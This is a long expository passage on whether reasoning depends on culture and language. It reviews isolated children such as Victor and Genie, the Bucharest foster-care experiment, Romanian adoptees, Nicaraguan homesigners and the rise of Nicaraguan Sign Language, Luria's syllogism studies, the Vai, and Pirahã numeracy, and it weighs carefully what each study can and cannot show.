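In January 1800, a boy who looked about twelve came out of the woods near Saint-Sernin in southern France. Villagers had seen him naked in the woods several times before. Nobody found out when he had entered the woods or who had left him there, though a long scar on his throat suggested that someone had tried to kill him. He did not speak, and he ignored a pistol shot but turned round when someone cracked a walnut. Philippe Pinel, the leading psychiatrist in Paris, judged him an incurable idiot. A younger doctor, Jean Itard, thought he merely lacked education, named him Victor and taught him for about five years.

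Victor learned to spell *lait*, the French for milk, with movable letters, and to fetch objects when Itard showed him their written names. At first he took the word "book" to mean one particular book, but he later applied it to others. When his chalk became too short to grip, he made a holder for it from a larding needle. He never learned to talk, and Itard eventually gave up. Victor lived with Itard's housekeeper, Madame Guérin, until he died in 1828. He could generalise and improvise a tool with only a few written words, although by then he had been among people and their tools for years.

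Genie (a pseudonym) was about 20 months old when her father shut her in a back bedroom in California. He strapped her to a child's toilet by day and usually tied her into a sleeping bag inside a covered crib at night. He fed her little except baby food and cereal, beat her if she made a sound, and forbade the family to speak near her. In November 1970, when Genie was 13 years and 7 months old, her mother, who was almost blind, walked into a social services office with her by mistake. Genie's hearing was normal, but she understood only a few words and scored at about the level of a 13-month-old on early tests.

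Genie's IQ then rose from 38 in 1971 to 74 in 1977 on an intelligence test that requires no language. (IQ compares a person with others of the same age. The average is 100, and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.) Her abilities were very uneven, which the total scores don't show. She did as well as adults on tests that involve seeing a whole in scattered parts, such as finding a face in a patchwork of black and white shapes, but only about as well as a very young child on tests of memory for the order of things. It would be misleading to say simply that she could or could not reason.

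Genie picked up vocabulary faster than anyone expected, but she learned grammar slowly and incompletely. How much grammar she learned is uncertain. *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), a review of the published accounts, finds serious discrepancies in what researchers reported about her abilities. From 1975 she lived in a series of homes, in some of which the carers abused her, and she lost much of the speech she had gained. Her mother stopped all testing in 1978, so nobody knows how far Genie could have progressed in better circumstances.

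### Anna, Isabelle and the Czech twins

The American sociologist Kingsley Davis described two girls who were born outside marriage in 1932 and hidden by their families. Anna spent her first months in several places. After that her mother kept her in an upstairs room, fed her almost nothing but milk and rarely touched her. Anna was nearly six when officials removed her in 1938, and she could not walk, talk or feed herself. Over the next four years she learned to walk, string beads, build with blocks, follow simple instructions and speak in phrases. She died of jaundice at ten. A psychologist who examined her had expected her to reach the mental level of a six- or seven-year-old at most.

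Isabelle spent her first six and a half years in a dark room with her mother, who could neither hear nor speak. The two communicated by gesture. When the authorities learned of her, rickets had bowed her legs, she made only a croaking sound, and she scored at the level of a 19-month-old on an intelligence test. Specialists thought her feeble-minded. A speech clinic nevertheless gave her intensive training, and she first tried to say a word after about a week. Within about a year she could write, retell a story and add numbers up to ten. By eight and a half she had reached a normal level for her age, and at fourteen she had completed the sixth grade at an ordinary school.

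A child who can add up to ten can also lay out seven pebbles from memory. Isabelle spent more than six years without number words, then learned to use them in months. She seems to have lacked the words and the teaching rather than the capacity to learn. Her progress fits less well with Heyes's view that people must first learn how to copy, though Isabelle may have learned this from her mother.

The Czech psychologist Jarmila Koluchová followed identical twin boys, born in 1960, whose mother died soon after their birth. They spent eleven months in a children's home and about six months with an aunt, then went to live with their father and a stepmother, who shut them in an unheated closet, locked them in the cellar and beat them. When the authorities intervened, the boys were about seven and had rickets. They could barely walk, hardly spoke, did not understand pictures and communicated with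 each other largely by gestures. Their IQs were 80 and 72 at eight, after more than a year of care, and 100 and 101 at fourteen. Both later completed vocational training and had families of their own.

| | Isolation began | Age when found | Company | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | Unknown | About 12 | None known | Understood some written words, never talked |
| Genie | 20 months | 13 years 7 months | Almost none | Nonverbal IQ of 74 at about 20, incomplete grammar |
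| Anna | About 6 months | Nearly 6 | Almost none | Spoke in phrases, died at 10 |
| Isabelle | Birth | 6½ | Her mother | Normal schooling at 14 |
| The twins | 18 months | About 7 | Each other | IQs of 100 and 101 at 14 |

Isabelle and the twins, who largely caught up, were much younger than Victor and Genie when help came. That pattern fits a sensitive period, a stretch of early life when an experience has effects that it cannot fully produce later. But Anna did far worse than Isabelle, even though she was slightly younger when she got help. Isabelle and the twins had all had company, which gave them someone to communicate with and probably some affection.

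### Why these cases cannot isolate culture

Davis recognised that the company they had in isolation was not the only difference between Anna and Isabelle. Isabelle had expert training, while Anna had little. Anna's mother had an IQ of about 50, so Anna might have had a disability even if she had grown up in an ordinary home. These facts are enough to explain the difference between the girls without reference to what they learned from other people before they were found.

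Prior disability is a possible explanation for Victor and Genie too. Some later writers have thought that Victor was autistic and that his parents abandoned him for that reason. When Genie was 14 months old, a paediatrician raised the possibility of an intellectual disability. Her father, who already believed she was disabled, took this as confirmation and hid her partly for that reason. Doctors later found no brain damage, but researchers continued to disagree about whether she had been disabled from birth. In cases like these the disability may have led to the isolation, so even a perfect correlation between isolation and poor reasoning would not show that isolation caused the poor reasoning.

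Hunger, beatings, darkness and lack of affection could each have harmed these children's development. Several of them also had little chance to move around or handle objects, which should matter if the argument from action is right. Genie had only a few plastic containers, empty cotton reels and two raincoats to play with, and only on rare occasions. Victor is a partial exception because he could move freely in the woods, but so little is known about his first decade that his case cannot show whether culture or action matters more.

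Stories of children raised by animals are even weaker evidence. The most famous is about Amala and Kamala, two girls whom the missionary Joseph Singh said he had taken from a wolves' den in Bengal in 1920. Singh ran the orphanage where they lived, and his diary is the main source. In an earlier version of the story, he said a villager had given him the girls. They may have had disabilities and been abandoned by their parents, in which case Singh's descriptions of their behavior are not evidence of how living with wolves affects children.

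### The Bucharest experiment

Studies of orphanages include more children than cases of isolation do, but most have a selection problem. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reviews decades of research in which children who left institutions at older ages generally had lower IQs. Families might have chosen the healthiest and liveliest babies first, leaving behind children who would have done worse anywhere.

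The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this by assigning children at random. Its researchers screened 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for young abandoned children, and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes. They drew numbers for the remaining 136 from a hat. Half the children went to foster families, at an average age of 21 months, and half stayed in institutional care. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the project recruited and paid 56 families itself. For comparison, the researchers also followed 72 local children who had always lived with their parents.

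Nelson (2007) reports that at four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the institutional group and 109 for the local children. The researchers counted every child in the group to which the child had been randomly assigned, even if the child later moved, because the authorities might have moved the more able children first. Only 20 of the 68 children in the institutional group were still in institutions by that age, so the eight-point difference between the foster and institutional groups probably understates the effect of moving from an institution to a family.

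The gain was still present at about age 18, when Humphreys, King and colleagues tested 95 of the original 136 children (*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, 2022). Those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 73 and the others 65, a difference of nine points after the researchers adjusted for people who scored at the bottom of the scale. Local children who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. The gap of more than 20 points between them and the foster group is weaker evidence about care, because parents who kept their children may have differed from those who gave them up, and the mothers' health in pregnancy may have differed too. The nine-point difference is much better evidence that upbringing mattered, because the institutional children were assigned to foster care at random.

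Children who moved to foster care earlier tended to do better, but it is hard to tell whether the benefit fell sharply after a particular age. At four and a half, children who had moved before 18 months had an average score of 85, compared with 87 for those who moved between 18 and 24 months, 78 for those who moved between 24 and 30 months, and 72 for those who moved after 30 months. The averages seem to drop for children who moved after age two. But the groups were small, with only eight children in the last, and a steady loss of about 0.6 points for each extra month in the institution fits the scores nearly as well. Nelson preferred this simpler interpretation.

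Children who entered foster care sooner had also lived there longer by the time of the test. To separate the two factors, the project compared two groups who had spent similar lengths of time with their foster families. One group had joined their families at an average age of 12 months and lived with them for an average of 18 months, while the other had joined at 27 months and lived with them for 16. The earlier group scored 90 and the later group 83, a difference that could easily be chance. At age 18, each month's delay in placement was associated with an IQ 0.8 points lower, though placement age explained only 6 percent of the variation. Some of the children had also changed homes repeatedly. Those who stayed with their original foster family did best, but ability may partly explain who stayed, since families may find it harder to keep a child with severe difficulties.

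### The Romanian adoptees in Britain

After Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, foreign families began adopting children from the country's institutions. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed 165 who came to Britain between the ages of two weeks and 43 months, along with 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. How long a Romanian child had spent in an institution depended largely on the child's age when the regime fell. Selection bias is therefore less of a concern than in most adoption studies, though the children were not randomly assigned. The Romanian children had experienced 12.5 months of deprivation on average, and nearly all of them moved into stable, well-off families.

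Most of the Romanian adoptees arrived with severe delays. By age six, those who had spent less than six months in an institution were doing about as well as the British adoptees. The 98 who had spent longer were much more likely to have an IQ below 80 at both six and 11, but by their early twenties this difference was no longer detectable. Other difficulties persisted, including inattention, overfamiliarity with strangers and symptoms resembling autism. In the long-stay group, 36 percent were unemployed, compared with 14 percent of the British adoptees. About a fifth of the long-stay group had none of the measured problems at any age.

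The recovery in IQ is evidence that people can improve a lot after a bad start, but it doesn't show that they caught up completely. The estimate for young adults is very imprecise (a difference in log odds of 0.6, with a standard error of 2.0), so the long-stay group could have had much higher or much lower odds of low IQ than the British adoptees. The researchers also used two parts of an IQ test in adulthood, compared with four at age 15, and about a quarter of the participants had dropped out.

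A cut-off at 80 can also hide a moderate difference. Suppose British adoptees averaged 100 and the long-stay group 93, with the usual spread of scores. About 9 percent of the British group and 19 percent of the long-stay group would then fall below 80. With the 39 and 72 people who remained in the study, comparing those percentages would miss the difference about seven times in ten, while comparing average scores would miss it about one time in three. Researchers later studying adult performance did find differences. PsyPost's *Even short periods of childhood deprivation can cause lasting neurological changes* (2021) describes an analysis by Golm and colleagues that points to lasting cognitive deficits, and *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* cites evidence that differences in brain structure partly account for the adoptees' lower IQs.

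Neither study was suited to finding a deadline for leaving an institution, so the six-month divide in Britain and the apparent two-year divide in Bucharest may not conflict. The youngest foster child in Bucharest was six months old at placement, so that study could not have detected a change before that age. In Britain, the children who had spent longest in institutions were also the oldest when they left, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the length of deprivation from its timing. Deaf people who learn their first language late provide clearer evidence about sensitive periods for language.

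### What the orphanage studies varied

Leaving an institution changed almost everything in a child's life at once. Before they came to Britain, many of the children were malnourished, had hardly any contact with adults and spent their days in cots without toys, according to *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*. Their new families gave them conversation and picture books, but also better food, affection and room to crawl. Their improvement could therefore have come from the cultural input, from the chance to act on objects, or from something else, such as better food or affection.

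Humphreys and colleagues tested whether other improvements from foster care could explain the Bucharest foster children's advantage in IQ. The quality of care in early childhood accounted statistically for 49 percent of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver for 71 percent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because the two overlap.) Height, weight, head size and motor development did not account for a significant share. This is some evidence against explanations based on food or movement alone, but the sample was small and the researchers had not assigned these factors at random. The results also don't separate affection from culture, because an attentive foster mother probably talks to a child more, and the study's measure of care quality included how much the caregiver stimulated the child's development.

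The separate parts of the IQ test do not clearly show an effect specific to language. At 18, the foster care group's advantage was largest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points. Its advantage in perceptual reasoning, which is measured with visual puzzles, was 6 points and not statistically significant, but the uncertainty around that figure runs from about −2 to 14, so the two effects could easily be equal. The young people who had lived in institutions were also about as far behind the local children in perceptual reasoning (22 points) as in verbal comprehension (24).

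The Bucharest experiment shows that a better overall upbringing can raise performance on reasoning tests, even after a poor start, and that the benefit can last into adulthood. This supports the claim that reasoning ability depends on environment, but it doesn't show how much of the nine points came from culture. It also doesn't show what would happen without any culture, since even the children who stayed in institutions heard Romanian, wore clothes and ate with spoons. Estimating what language contributes requires studying children who had food, affection and freedom to move, but no language they could perceive. Many deaf children with hearing parents have grown up in roughly that situation.

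## Deaf people who grew up without a shared language

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and few of those parents know a sign language. In countries with schools for the deaf, these children usually learn a sign language at school, though often late. Elsewhere, they may reach adulthood without learning any language, because they cannot hear speech and nobody nearby signs. Such people invent gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call the gestures homesign and the people homesigners.

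Homesigners provide the clearest human evidence about what language adds to reasoning, because they have had most of what Genie and the orphanage children lacked. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) describes four homesigners in Nicaragua who grew up in families, readily mix with friends and strangers, and show none of the social difficulties of autism. They have handled objects and moved about freely all their lives.

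They have also had plenty of culture. They wear clothes, use tools, earn and spend money, and can learn a trade by watching. Their gestures draw partly on those of hearing people. But they have missed language and nearly everything that people pass on through it, such as explanations, stories, gossip and arguments. Most have also missed school. Their results therefore show what a person can do with a great deal of culture but no established language, and are weak evidence about life without any culture.

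Their social lives are not quite ordinary either. Carrigan and Coppola (2017) found that homesigners' mothers understood descriptions in their own child's homesign less well than the same descriptions in Spanish. Deaf users of American Sign Language, who had never seen the homesigns before, understood them better than the mothers did. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a Nicaraguan boy, Julio, whose relatives, apart from his grandmother, had little to do with him. A homesigner may therefore get less attention than a hearing sibling, and less of that attention may make sense to the child.

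### Exact number

Some Amazonian peoples have no words for large exact numbers and do badly at matching large sets, but they also have little occasion to count. Nicaraguans use prices and wages every day, so Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, could test whether living among people who count is enough to match large sets exactly without a shared language. They recruited four homesigners aged 20 to 29, who had jobs and did not know one another. All four recognised coins and banknotes and could judge which were worth more. The researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language for comparison. The experimenter knew no sign language and explained the tasks to the deaf signers with the same gestures she used with the homesigners.

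In one task, participants looked at a card and reported how many things it showed. The homesigners held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two or three things. For larger sets, up to 20, they were usually close but exactly right only 44 percent of the time. When both groups saw the card for just a second or two, the homesigners were right on about 31 percent of the larger sets and the hearing adults, who had no time to count, on 34 percent. The two groups were therefore about equally good at estimating. Given more time, the hearing adults counted and did well, while the homesigners improved only a little.

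The homesigners did understand that a large set has an exact size. The experimenter put up to 20 objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then stirred the objects, left them alone, doubled them, took one out or put it back. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97 percent of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it and nearly always adjusted their answer in the right direction. They knew that removing one object from nine leaves a different number, but they had no reliable way to find the new number.

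In another task, almost the same as the problem of the seven hidden pebbles, the experimenter laid out poker chips and covered them as soon as the participant began to lay out a matching set. Spaepen and colleagues used six versions of this task, some with chips and some with knocks on the fist. Across all six, the homesigners matched 93 percent of sets of one to three but only 33 percent of larger ones, compared with 91 percent for the hearing adults and 94 percent for the deaf signers. Even with the chips in full view, the homesigners matched only 61 percent of the larger sets, although they could have paired the chips one by one. Instead, they raised a finger for each chip and matched their fingers. None of them used fingers to keep track of knocks, although a tally would have helped most there.

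The study tested only four people, but a gap between 33 and over 90 percent is too large to put down to luck. The results are hard to reconcile with Piaget's theory, which implies that adults with decades of practice in handling objects should have discovered pairing off. They fit Spelke's view better, since she expects people to be exact up to three or four and to estimate above that. The homesigners had ten fingers available throughout, so the results also suggest that a lasting symbol is not enough unless the person knows how to use it.

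When a homesigner holds up five fingers, each finger may stand for one object without the whole hand meaning "five". In a later experiment, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2013), in *Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model*, found that homesigners could remember lists of gestures for objects and actions as well as other people remembered words or signs. They had more trouble with gestures for numbers, which would make sense if they had to remember a gesture for four as four separate items.

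The evidence does not show that people need a full language to represent exact numbers. Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, gave 11 matching and counting tasks to 30 deaf and 10 hearing adults. They concluded that a person needs a memorised sequence of number symbols, which can be unconventional, and that living in a society that counts is not enough. According to a Columbia University page on Senghas's research, some adults who could not recite a count list could still judge large sets exactly in certain situations. Most homesigners may therefore be missing quite a small piece of culture, which hearing children happen to receive through language.

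### Late language and small numbers

If core knowledge handles sets of up to three, late exposure to language should not affect how children represent them. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) predicted this, but found in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* that late exposure made children worse at representing them. They tested 153 American children aged three to seven; 57 could hear and 96 were deaf or hard of hearing. Some had been exposed to English or American Sign Language from birth. The others had received a hearing aid or implant at an average age of two, or joined a signing school at about three and a half.

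The children played with a wooden elephant. An experimenter dropped balls into its head, and either all of them or all but one came out of its trunk. The child then had to decide whether to congratulate the elephant or make it sneeze out a missing ball. Quam and colleagues counted a child as successful only if the child was right both when two balls went in and two came out, and when three went in and two came out. The odds of success were about 2.6 times as high for children with early language as for the others, whether they signed or spoke. (If 60 percent of the later group had succeeded, for example, odds of that size would mean about 80 percent of the early group.)

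This is surprising because infants about a year old can keep track of three hidden objects. But a child who guessed would pass both trials a quarter of the time, and two trials are too few to distinguish a child who cannot track three balls from one whose attention wandered. The early group also came from better-off families on average. Quam and colleagues adjusted for social status and the difference remained, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. They acknowledge that late exposure to language can affect working memory, and that the children had to follow instructions and answer in words or signs. The experiment supports the claim that learning language late makes this task harder more strongly than the claim that it damages core knowledge of number.

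Children who understood counting did better with the elephant too. Number words may help a child think of three balls as a set, or a good grasp of small sets may help a child learn number words. Data collected at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Space, analogy and negation

Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, studied deaf children in Istanbul who could not hear speech and whose hearing parents had not exposed them to sign. These children did not use gestures for spatial relations such as "on top". A second group of such children saw where a card was in a box with three levels and had to find the matching place in another box. They did worse than hearing children who had scored as well as they had on a different test.

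The results suggest that a word such as "middle" helps a child notice that two places correspond. The two studies used different children, so they do not show that the children who lacked spatial gestures were the ones who struggled. Homesigners also do not seem to have a general problem with space, since the four adults in Spaepen's experiment could imagine an object rotating as well as their hearing siblings and friends could. Children without spatial language may eventually catch up at matching places.

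Analogy has a similar structure. Completing "bird is to nest as dog is to" requires finding a relation and applying it to something else. Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, tested over 600 deaf pupils aged 7 to 18. Those who had signed from birth with a deaf parent did better on analogies at every age. Scores also tended to be lower for pupils who had joined their school later, especially after the age of 12.

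The analogies were in American Sign Language, so a pupil who does not know the sign for "kennel" will fail even if they reason well. Late arrivals had often transferred because they were failing at another school, so some would probably have scored badly even with earlier exposure to signing. The researchers had no information on family income. Quam and colleagues cite a test that avoids the vocabulary problem by asking children to find similarities between pictures. Deaf children with delayed access to language did worse on that test too. This makes a deficit only in vocabulary less likely, but does not rule out other differences between the families as an explanation.

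The evidence about logic is much thinner. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013), in *Communicating about quantity without a language model*, include negation among the features that researchers have found in homesign. But negation clearly expresses logic only when it denies that a statement is true, and someone who shakes his head at a plate of food may just be refusing it. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024) describe an influential account by Lois Bloom, in which hearing children first use "no" to reject things, then to remark that something is missing, and only around their second birthday to deny that a statement is true.

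A researcher could test reasoning by elimination without words by hiding a toy in one of two boxes, showing that the first is empty, and seeing whether the person goes straight to the second. Experiments with homesigners have concentrated on number, space and other minds, so how homesigners would do on a series of such problems is uncertain. Spaepen's experiment with the box of objects gives some indirect evidence. The homesigners could work out that taking one object away and putting it back restores the original number, which is a short chain of reasoning about objects they could not see.

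People who learn their first language late give a further hint. Davidson and Mayberry (2015) found that deaf adults with late exposure to language were good at drawing unstated conclusions in general, but drew fewer of those that depend on a contrast between conventionally paired words such as "some" and "all". For example, a listener who hears that some of the guests have left will normally infer that others are still there.

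### How Nicaraguan Sign Language arose

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, 2024) reports that a school opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils. It became publicly accessible in 1979 and grew to about 50 deaf pupils, then 125 in 1981 and 251 in 1983. The teachers initially used only spoken Spanish. The children brought their own homesigns and used them with one another outside lessons, and a common language began to form.

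Researchers call these children the first cohort. A second cohort joined between the mid-1980s and early 1990s and learned to sign from the teenagers already there. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* distinguishes three processes that create such a language: individuals improvise, they interact, and new learners pick up what they have made.

A deaf child without a shared language can improvise some features of one. Homesigners have consistent gestures for things and actions, and adult homesigners mark the grammatical subject of a sentence. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) argues that deaf children also develop distinct handshapes like those that sign languages use to build their vocabulary. But hearing relatives never fully adopt a homesigner's system, and they use it only with the deaf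 person. Nobody learns it as a first language, so it generally disappears when its inventor dies.

The second cohort changed the language as well as learning it. When Nicaraguans who can hear describe a cat rolling down a hill, they tend to show the rolling and the descent in a single hand movement. Second-cohort signers were more likely to make one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine the same "down" with jumping or crawling. The youngest children also introduced the systematic use of space in the grammar, although the adults had more experience and more complicated things to say.

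Byrnes used this example to argue that inheriting a culture is unnecessary, but the children did inherit some raw material. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) traces the facial expressions that signers use in questions back to those of hearing Nicaraguans. More importantly, the second cohort developed a richer language because it could build on the first cohort's. Within about ten years, the school had produced a small example of cumulative culture. The differences between the cohorts also let psychologists test whether a richer language improves reasoning.

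### Understanding mistaken beliefs

A false-belief test measures whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Most hearing children answer correctly from age four or five. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews an Australian study that gave deaf children three tests of this kind. Those who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.4 at age nine, compared with 2.5 for hearing children half their age. Deaf children who had signed at home from birth passed 2.7, so deafness itself did not explain the late signers' low scores.

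Deaf children with deaf parents get an early start, and they can also follow talk about absent people and things for years, including what someone thinks or wants. Later conversation may matter too. In Estonia, children who had signed from birth did as well as hearing children if their school used sign language, but worse if it taught only in speech.

*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared first-cohort and second-cohort signers in Nicaragua. Scientific American describes the test as a series of pictures in which two boys store a toy under a bed, one leaves and the other moves it. The second cohort did better, though its members were younger and had less life experience. Both groups had started signing before the age of six, so an earlier start does not explain the difference. First-cohort signers used signs for mental states, such as "think" and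 "know", less often. Over the next two years they were exposed to such signs more, and their test scores rose, although not to the maximum.

Grammar, as well as vocabulary, may help children understand false beliefs. de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, emphasise sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread". The whole sentence can be true even if Miriam bought the bread, so it gives a child a way to keep someone's false claim separate from the facts. Among 258 hearing children aged three to five, understanding these sentences was the strongest direct predictor of success at false-belief reasoning by the end of the study. They also cite an experiment in which training Mandarin-speaking children on such sentences improved their understanding of false beliefs, which is better evidence of cause than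 a correlation. Studies of Cantonese have not found that children need to master these sentences first, so this grammar may be one of several ways children come to understand false beliefs.

Gagne and Coppola tested people with no established language, comparing the four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, with six first-cohort signers and eight hearing adults who had had little or no schooling. They began with abilities that children normally develop before or at about the same time as an understanding of false beliefs. Each participant sat opposite the experimenter, with two pictures back to back between them, and indicated which picture the experimenter could see. Everyone got this right. Participants then chose the picture that showed how a mug or toy truck looked from the experimenter's side. The groups did about equally well, but one homesigner and one hearing adult mostly chose their own view.

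In the next task, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face down and replaced the duck with a truck. All the participants correctly answered that the photograph would show the duck. The task resembles a false-belief test because the print no longer matches the scene, but it does not require reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

The false-belief tests used as little language as possible. Participants first made each mistake themselves. They chose the fullest of three plates of cookies and found that its four cookies were ceramic. Later they matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes and found that it contained a key. Then someone who had not seen any of this came in, and participants marked on a picture what they thought the newcomer would choose. They earned five córdobas for each correct prediction. Practice rounds with stickers showed that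 they understood the game and knew that other people might have different preferences.

| Number who passed | Homesigners | First-cohort signers | Unschooled hearing adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture the other person sees | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| What the photograph shows | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Ceramic cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

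The homesigners failed by predicting that the newcomer would act on what they themselves knew. They expected the newcomer to pick the plate with two real cookies and to match the matchbox with the lock. They had not forgotten the trick, because then they would have expected the newcomer to pick the fullest plate, which was the right answer. Once the newcomer had discovered the truth, their predictions were correct.

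With such small groups, though, the difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie test. If those seven passes were assigned at random, all four homesigners would fail about 11 percent of the time. For the matchbox test, which only four participants passed, the figure is 33 percent. The results are persuasive mainly because they agree with the much larger body of research on deaf children who learned a language late.

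The homesigners may also understand more than they showed. The experimenters could hear, and deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners might have assumed that the newcomer knew about the trick. Gagne and Coppola suggest that tracking where people look might reveal understanding that a test of deliberate choices misses. Such tests would be hard to interpret at present, because researchers have often failed to replicate their results with infants.

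The failures among people who had a language are harder to explain. Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and had not improved since. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Pyers and Senghas measured over two years, although they used a different test. Half of the hearing adults, who had spoken Spanish all their lives, failed the cookie test. It is hard to believe that these four adults had never understood that someone else could be mistaken. They may have understood it in everyday life but not applied it to an odd game with plates and laminated pictures.

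Gagne and Coppola point out that the hearing adults lived in fairly self-sufficient families and spent most of their time with people they knew well, who could fill in whatever they missed. Schooling gives people practice in answering artificial questions, but the hearing adults and the homesigners had both had almost none. The lack of schooling therefore cannot explain why some of the hearing adults passed when none of the homesigners did, but it may explain why so many of the hearing adults failed.

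## Reasoning across societies and levels of schooling

Psychologists have given reasoning tests to unschooled people in many places besides Nicaragua. These people all have a language, tools and elders who teach them, so their scores cannot show how someone without culture would reason. Comparing them with other groups can show which abilities depend on particular parts of culture, such as number words, writing or school.

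### The white bears

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, a close colleague of Vygotsky, led expeditions to Central Asia. The government was collectivising farms and opening literacy classes there, so Luria could compare illiterate villagers with neighbours who had recently had a little schooling. His book *Cognitive Development*, published in English in 1976, describes the problems he gave them. Several were syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements regardless of what else the listener knows. In one, Luria told villagers that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. He then asked what colour the bears there were.

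One illiterate man of 37 replied that he had seen only a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. When Luria pressed him, he said that only someone who had been there could answer, and that he might believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear. He was a little more willing to reason about cotton, which he knew. When told that England was cold and damp, he said that cotton would not grow there if it was cold, then added that it would if the soil was good. Villagers with a year or two of schooling generally accepted Luria's statements and gave the expected answers.

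Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers reasoned well about their own experience but had not learned to reason from words alone. Yet the man's refusal was itself a valid argument. People cannot say what lives in a place they have not seen, he had not seen Novaya Zemlya, and so he could not say what lived there. He seems to have rejected the rule that one must accept whatever the questioner asserts. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner later found something similar among unschooled farmers in Liberia. When they argued from the statements in the problem, they were nearly always right, and their wrong answers mostly came from relying on what they already knew.

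*The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) mentions that unschooled people do much better on reasoning problems set in an imaginary world. A change of story could hardly make them able to draw inferences if they weren't already, so their refusals to answer are better evidence that the task is unfamiliar than that they can't reason logically. But working out what follows from statements one has no reason to believe is a useful skill. Mathematicians and lawyers do it constantly, and most people seem to get into the habit at school.

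### Reading without school among the Vai

Luria's better-educated villagers had learned to read, sat in classrooms and joined collective farms at about the same time, so he could not tell which of these had changed their answers. Scribner and Michael Cole found a place where people could learn to read without going to school. The Vai of north-western Liberia have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. People learned it from a friend or relative and used it mainly for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read the Qur'an in Arabic, and others went to schools that taught in English. Many could not read at all.

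In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported testing several hundred Vai adults on sorting, memory and logic problems. People who could read the Vai script did no better than people who could not read on most of the problems, including syllogisms, which is evidence against the idea that writing changes reasoning in general. People who had attended an English-language school did better on syllogisms and were especially good at explaining their answers.

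Each kind of literacy brought smaller benefits that matched what its users practised. Vai script has a sign for each syllable and does not normally separate words, and its readers were better at understanding sentences that a speaker had broken up into syllables. They also explained a board game more clearly to someone who was not present, a task rather like writing a letter. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at remembering a list that grew by one word at a time, which is how they had memorised verses.

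These adults were not randomly assigned to their scripts, but selection should have made the readers perform better in general, and they did not. The study is therefore good evidence that learning to read does not by itself transform reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of reading a lot, because the Vai had no libraries of science or philosophy in their script.

### Societies with few number words

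In 1690 John Locke described people from Brazil who had no names for numbers above five but could express larger numbers by showing their own fingers and those of others present. Butterworth and Reeve, in *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*, interpret Locke as thinking that number words help people keep quantities distinct but are not needed for the idea of number. Researchers have since tested this view in societies whose languages have few number words or none.

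The Pirahã, who hunt and gather along a river in the Brazilian Amazon, have three words for quantity, which Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, translated as roughly "one", "two" and "many". He set out batteries, nuts or sticks and asked seven Pirahã to match the number, though most of his data came from four men. They were accurate up to two or three objects. Beyond that, their answers scattered around the right number with a standard deviation of about 15 percent of it, similar to that of college students' estimates. Using their fingers did not help much. One man looking at eight objects held up five fingers, then eight, then ten. Gordon concluded that people without a counting system cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five.

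Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the work with 14 adults, using spools of thread and balloons. Even the word for "one" was relative, because people who watched a pile shrink from ten spools used it for as many as six. Yet these adults laid out the right number of balloons in 54 of 56 trials when the spools stayed in view, but in only 24 of 56 when the experimenter hid them. They evidently understood that one balloon too many was a mistake, but had no reliable way to remember the number. Nicaraguan homesigners had similar trouble with hidden sets.

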